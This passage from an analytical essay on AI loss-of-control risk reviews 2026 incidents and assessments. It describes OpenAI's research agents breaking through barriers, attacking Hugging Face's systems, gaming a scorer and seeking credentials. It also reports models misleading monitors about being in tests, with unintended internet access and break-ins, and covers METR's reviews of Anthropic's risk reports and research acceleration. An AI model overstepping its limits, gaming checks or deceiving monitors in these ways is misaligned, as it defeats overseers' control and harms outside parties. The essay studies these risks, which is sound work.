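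The most likely explanation for these results is that training determined how readily each model exceeded its limits, and engineering determined whether anyone outside was harmed. Engineering alone doesn't explain the results, because models in the same situation behaved so differently. A fixed drive to break rules doesn't explain them either, because most of the models responded to information about what was real or allowed.

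Some of the most useful evidence is still missing. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to ask after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

Which reading was right made no difference to Hugging Face, but it matters for prevention and for predicting how far a more capable system would go. If bad barriers were the only problem, better ones would solve it, but barriers have to hold every time, and these agents got through OpenAI's by finding previously unknown flaws. An agent with a lasting goal would still have a use for a stolen server after its task ended, while one pursuing only a passing score would have no reason to keep it.

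### What the agents did not do

Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that any agent copied its own weights out of OpenAI's systems. The agents depended on OpenAI's chips throughout. By the end of July OpenAI had shut down the research model and its relatives and locked away their weights. The incident falls far short of the strict definition of loss of control, which claim A uses, because people regained control within weeks and the burden was bearable. Under the European Union's looser definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for the 12 days between the first notes and its discovery of the attack.

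The agents' goals also seem to have been narrow. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task in its four earlier incidents, and AISI likewise concluded that its agents were trying to complete the challenge. Several OpenAI agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. This is the opposite of the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. But many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing and had little to lose, so their behavior is weak evidence of how an agent that still expects to succeed would act. Omohundro's prediction that the robot would seek resources fits the evidence better, since two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in credentials or infrastructure that might prove useful later.

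These events partly support claim A. When the barrier failed, the agents did not set themselves up beyond OpenAI's reach, and they showed poor judgement by spending days on a check that didn't exist. But that support depends on the goals they happened to pursue and on their reliance on OpenAI's computers. Before July, a defender of the claim could also have pointed to the barrier, or to the models' tendency to obey a stated limit.

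The incidents seriously weaken the argument that LLMs can't act against instructions in a sustained way. Tayyar Madabushi found it reassuring that somebody has to specify a model's task. OpenAI specified both the task and the only permitted method, but the agents pursued the task while ignoring the restriction, and worked for days on plans that no person had suggested. However, the agents also gave one another assignments, which METR notes they may have treated as instructions. This doesn't apply to Anthropic's incidents, in each of which a single copy of Claude worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

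LeCun's formula for accumulating errors doesn't describe the July attack well either. Individual agents failed constantly, some by crashing their own computers and others by running out of budget. But their notes stayed on the message board, where other agents continued their work and warned newcomers not to repeat the experiments that had ended earlier runs.

The agents failed often and made little effort to hide from people, which should have made them easy to catch, but OpenAI carried on testing despite signs of trouble in May, June and early July. Companies have since improved their monitoring. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on this kind of conduct, those that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing around it was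 real.

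## How much AI research is already done by AI

If LLM agents are becoming the automated researchers, claims A and B are about successive versions of one technology. People who call LLMs harmless and automated machine learning dangerous usually treat the two as separate systems. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this shift has gone, because most of the work happens inside a few companies, on models they haven't released. METR got a closer look at one of those companies in the autumn of 2026.

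### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarises the assessment METR published on 5 November. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

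The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网 reported that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but the real uncertainty is wider. Brinsa points out that the interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test tasks were, the ratio ranged from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The ratio was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or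 that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also had evidence that it couldn't publish. From all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

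METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is AI's share of the extra speed, not of the research itself. If the pace has doubled, one way to divide the credit is to give AI a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else 2^0.2, or about 1.15. METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

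Readers can't check most of this. METR writes in its assessment that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its account of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

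The public and private versions of a report can give different impressions. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report contained a central estimate just below 2 and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

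METR's independence makes the assessment much better evidence than a company's claims about itself. The published scores support the finding that progress sped up, but the finding that AI is the main reason rests largely on METR's judgement of material that outsiders cannot see.

### Code, tasks and overall progress

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that the typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

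AI's share of the code, even if measured perfectly, is a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose writing code takes up a quarter of a researcher's time. If AI wrote 100% of the code instantly, the researcher would work only 1.33 times as fast, and slower than that if somebody had to review the code.

The same problem arises for speed-ups on individual tasks. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *f* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the speed-up of the whole is

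1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

If half the work goes ten times faster, a job that took 100 hours takes 55, with 50 for the unchanged half and 5 for the other. That is a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

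The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but the mix changes. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tries far more of them. The extra experiments have some value, so the true gain can exceed the figure in the table. But the team hadn't thought them worth a day or two of work, so counting each one at the time it used to take would exaggerate their value.

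In informal polls in October, which Anthropic's staff answered by adding emoji to Slack messages, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees had already claimed a fourfold gain in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, on a straightforward reading, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

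A gain in researchers' speed also produces a smaller gain in progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's estimate how much help researchers must be getting. (Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units with no faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, triple their earlier contribution. Because AI's role is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

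The growth model makes the simple assumption that research effort is the square root of labour times experiments. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast, without more chips for experiments, then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, the help has to keep growing to hold the new pace, so Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

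The match is less impressive than it looks, partly because the answer depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for three quarters of research effort instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would take only about four times as much labour. A tenfold gain would also require AI to speed up at least 90% of what researchers do, as the table shows. AI may well assist people with nearly everything, but METR reports that it can't yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training a model, where researchers described only "signs of life".

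### Research with a score and research without one

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of what AI can do by itself. Chen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user, invented claims and power-seeking, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

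Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results on a leaderboard and could build on one another's code. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the results on all of them. A monitoring model rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the test data, and the researchers kept one further test hidden from the agents.

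The agents reduced all ten faults without significant damage to the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on the hidden test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%.

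Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The stronger evidence is that 30 new runs started from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For this kind of problem, a person's suggestion about where to begin seems to add little.

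People still had the essential job of deciding what counted as success. They picked the faults, checked the tests and designed the score. This mattered a great deal because methods that the agents developed against a single test did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the measures, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

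Models have done worse at research that has no score. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems for its November tests, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so their preferences are a poor basis for choosing between research ideas.

Models can choose well between research ideas when a benchmark can test them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts. This skill is different from recognising a worthwhile question for which nobody has built a benchmark.

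A team of agents that can test about 150 methods in two days hardly needs good judgement, because it can use the scores to separate good ideas from bad. Judgement matters much more when a single experiment, such as a large training run, takes weeks on thousands of chips and the company can run only a few. It also matters in deciding what to measure. So for now, humans seem most likely to keep choosing the questions, designing the tests and deciding which ideas deserve a large share of the computing power.

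Safety research depends heavily on those parts, so it may speed up less than capabilities research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system was safe, even if none of the agents were trying to sabotage the work. Where answers are hard to check, ordinary mistakes could go unnoticed and end up in the overall estimate of risk. A company could then have a lot of research indicating that its next model was safe, and nobody could tell whether that research was any good.

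### Forecasts of full automation

METR's assessment changed some forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had given its views in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, then saw an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This means, roughly, a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. They estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

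The group's method may partly explain such a large shift. In August the group had started to forecast the automation of coding by taking the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, subtracting one, and extrapolating how fast the result doubles. A speed-up of 1.25 counts as 0.25, while a speed-up of 2 counts as 1, which is four times as much, so a surprisingly high measurement can bring the forecast forward a long way. The group posted its November update in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

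Other forecasts are only slightly later. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen cautions that both men work for companies that gain from such expectations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

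Opinion was more divided before these results. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely highly automated research was. Some saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Doubters have since had to revise their views somewhat. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But several of the newer forecasts depend on the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each relied on separate data.

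### Is the loop sustaining itself?

AI can double a company's research speed without starting a runaway process, because each improvement may not make the next one come sooner.

Cotra argues that AI has already begun to accelerate AI research. If researchers already do ten days' work in one, better models will soon speed them up further, and the models after those will arrive even sooner. A naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

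Tom Davidson, whose earlier estimates of a software explosion ranged very widely, was more cautious. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than expected, because METR found that a moderate gain in the models' scores went with a large gain in labour. The findings also count against the strictest view of computing bottlenecks, on which extra labour should have achieved very little without faster growth in chips.

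A shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and Davidson says the question of an explosion "still could go either way". Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The main rival explanation for the speedup in AI progress gives almost no role to research done by AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of posts on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR by comparing companies on Epoch's public index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in much the same way only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.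 Progress at the leading edge of the whole industry has not sped up a second time, as one might expect if AI had caused a further acceleration.

This seems to me the wrong place to look for a knockout on either side, because both explanations may hold at different times.

METR agrees that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to October 2026. The dispute is therefore about why progress stayed fast, and most of METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted evidence.

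The published scores can't settle how much AI research is already done by AI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump would come mostly from building a bigger model, and a company can't repeat it every few months.

The scores also don't curve upwards, as one would expect from a runaway loop that kept strengthening. They rise along one roughly straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards. Cotra's point about harder ideas could partly explain this, since AI's help may have to grow just to keep the line straight. But a lasting improvement in training methods could produce the same straight line, and one year of scores is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

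Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and thinks society couldn't handle that.

### Measurements that would show the loop closing

The most direct sign would be a further rise in the rate of progress, to well above 29 points a year, while the company's staff and computing power grew no faster than before. Anthropic's benchmarks may not show this, because its models already score close to the maximum on many of them. A second acceleration at OpenAI would also be informative, because OpenAI already had its gain from reasoning models in 2024 and nostalgebraist's explanation would not cover another one.

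Experiments could separate AI's contribution to research from other factors. A company could randomly assign some teams to work with an older model for a month, then compare their output with that of the other teams. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including trials that compare people and AI, but warn that such trials take a lot of effort. Repeating an experiment with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing, which staff surveys can't reliably do.

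Company records would provide evidence that is easier to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to equipment rather than people. If AI were taking over the work, a company could stop hiring researchers, or lose some, without slowing down. Researchers would first spend less time running experiments and more time checking them, and later spend less time checking too. Anthropic at first agreed to let METR examine how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped that check partway through.

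People at Anthropic still decide which ideas go into a large training run. If AI made those choices and the resulting models improved at least as fast as they do now, that would be much stronger evidence of a closed loop than any increase in the amount of code AI writes.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how often human reviewers miss AI errors, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments than people can review, and staff who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A company's research might therefore speed up while its ability to check that research gets worse.

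## What risk assessments say about present models

Formal risk assessments evaluate particular models on a particular date, so they bear on claim A more directly than general arguments about language models. The broadest is the February 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, to which more than 100 AI experts contributed. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control in the strict sense, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

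That finding supports claim A as of late 2025, before the agent incidents of July 2026. The October 2026 review, which found "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, was slightly less reassuring. Most formal assessments of the newest models come from the companies that built them, and METR has reviewed some of those assessments.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models up to 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

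Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. Two come close to loss of control as claim A uses the term. A model could copy itself out of the company and run on its own, or it could keep running inside the company without permission. The other six are forms of sabotage or manipulation, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding back doors in code, or corrupting the data that will train later models.

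The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some of it is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, so that it affects behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

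Eight claims supply the terms, in words and not numbers. They rest on different sorts of evidence.

| Claims | What Anthropic argues | What the argument rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Lack of ability |
| 2–4 | Known misalignment does little harm, and severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely or would do little | Observed behaviour and knowledge of the training |
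| 5–6 | Safeguards would probably limit the harm from whatever remains | Monitoring and barriers |
| 7–8 | The list of routes is sufficient, and deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Judgement about threats |

The evidence for claim 1 comes from tests of concealment, in which models did badly at reasoning without writing down their steps, leaving things out of their chain of thought, and disguising what they were doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

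Multiplying small probabilities can understate the risk if they all depend on the same assumption. To take invented numbers, suppose hidden misalignment has a 10% chance of existing, a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if nothing stops it, and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is then 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the models conceal things much better than the tests suggest, and that this would raise all three figures to 50%. The risk in that case is 12.5%, which brings the overall risk to about 0.7%, seven times the first estimate.

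Based on its eight claims alone, Anthropic would have called the risk very low. It chose "low" because it had become less certain about its models' behaviour. The system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, attributes this uncertainty to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The uncertainty also raised the rating for Mythos 5. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected that model's system card to give its alignment risk as "very low", but less than two months later a rating of "low" covered the same model.

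Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but finds several of the arguments for it weak, above all the assumption that Anthropic would notice if something went badly wrong. By his account, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Another lapse concerned misuse rather than misalignment, but it matters for how far anyone can rely on safeguards. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic did not notice the gap during those eleven months.

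### METR's reason for agreeing

On 20 October, METR published an outside review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk.

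The review also criticised the evidence for claim 1. A model can get past a monitor by persuading it that a harmful action is legitimate. Anthropic's concealment benchmark largely missed this method, which models have since used in real incidents. Some of those incidents also fitted the category of severe context-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely to do much harm. After reading examples of worrying behaviour in the private version, the reviewers judged that the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research higher, than the public version implied. They recommended that Anthropic have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

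Only a finding of limited ability can support the parrot view, and METR's finding supports it in part. The models fell short at tasks such as evading monitors, but METR did not suggest that a system trained on text could never learn to do them. The finding therefore supports claim A for the models of July 2026, but it is much weaker support for the view that no LLM will ever be dangerous.

For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they used internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. If that is right, claim A now depended on models being unable to keep a rogue deployment going while people tried to shut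 it down, rather than on their being unable to start one. METR's assessment did not cover indirect ways of undermining human control.

### The verdicts on automated research

Anthropic assesses the risk from automated research separately, and its February report rated that risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's chapter on this risk in May and agreed with the rating but not with Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research greatly before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating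 one.

By August, Anthropic had either moved this rating to "low" or kept it there with less confidence, depending on which earlier model is used for comparison. It did so because its best task-based tests had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish the newest models from more dangerous ones.

According to the ai.rud.is commentary, the rating stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. However, METR's May review gives the February rating for Opus 4.6 as "very low".

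METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In August, Anthropic had put the speed-up just short of a doubling, and METR's later measurements centred on about twice the old rate. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold.

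The two findings are compatible because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. Crossing the threshold means that the developer needs to re-examine its reasons for calling the risk low, and that the next generation may arrive sooner than the last one did. The November review is therefore reassuring about the July models, which is relevant to claim A, but it is also a warning about the risk described in claim B.

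Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is acceptable but expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold once a seemingly harmless model crosses it. Such changes may be sensible in a particular case, but they make ratings from different months harder to compare.

### What the assessors could not see

As models improve, outside testers find it harder to establish what they can't do, and increasingly rely on data from the companies that built them. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of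 success. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026).

METR had only ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and did not try to judge the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the October misalignment review or removed any passage from it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

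春夏冬 reports that six METR employees have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October. Anthropic can no longer block what they publish, but it can remove information in agreed categories and makes the final decision on what belongs in them. Cotra argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls companies' claims about loss of control "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. Readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the assessors' judgement, and they can't tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient.

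Another problem is that models may recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have realised that they were being tested. This uncertainty mostly weakens ratings based on good behaviour. A model that lacks the skill for a hard task will fail whether or not it recognises the test. A model that has the skill could fail on purpose, but it would need the sort of covert ability that claim 1 denies.

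Finally, an assessment may leave out the strongest models. Anthropic included Model 2, which it plans to use only internally. On a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. An assessment made in July can't cover a model finished in October. Claim A is therefore better supported for public models than for all existing models.

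### How quickly a verdict ages

A finding about Opus 4.6 still applies to that model after it has gone out of date as evidence about "current models". The table extrapolates from the models or evidence that each assessment covers to later dates, on the assumption that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues found.

| Assessment | Covers up to | Published | Growth by publication | Growth by early December 2026 |
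|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | End of November 2025 | February 2026 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| METR, agents at four companies | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Anthropic, August report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| METR, automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 2 times | 2.5 times |

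By the time METR confirmed that the July models posed little risk from automated research, the typical horizon of the best models had probably doubled. Horizons measure progress on software tasks, and a tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a catastrophe ten times as likely. Risk could stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly when models gain the last ability needed to cause a catastrophe, or some practical obstacle could keep it low however good they become at programming.

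How long a verdict remains valid therefore depends on how far the models fell short. If an escape needed a horizon ten times longer than the best model's, models would close that gap in a year at the present rate. They would close a threefold gap in less than six months. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives an expected interval of three to six months between reports, during which horizons would grow 1.8 to 3.2 times. Few of these assessments estimate the gap, though an estimate would be more useful than the word "low". Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster.

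### Surveys of expert opinion

Journalists often quote surveys of experts alongside these assessments, but the surveys are about future AI rather than present models. In one of the largest, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered that question. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

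About 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and that group's median was 10%. A catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so at least part of the difference comes from the phrasing or from who answered. Kauk cites an even larger disagreement in a forecasting tournament, where the estimates of specialists and people with a strong record of prediction differed about tenfold.

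The question has no time limit and concerns future advances, so the answers bear mainly on claim B. A researcher who was certain that no 2023 model could harm humanity might still have answered 50%. The respondents also had no special access to the models and didn't test them, so their answers are opinions rather than measurements of what any system could do.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Loss of control was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about the risk.
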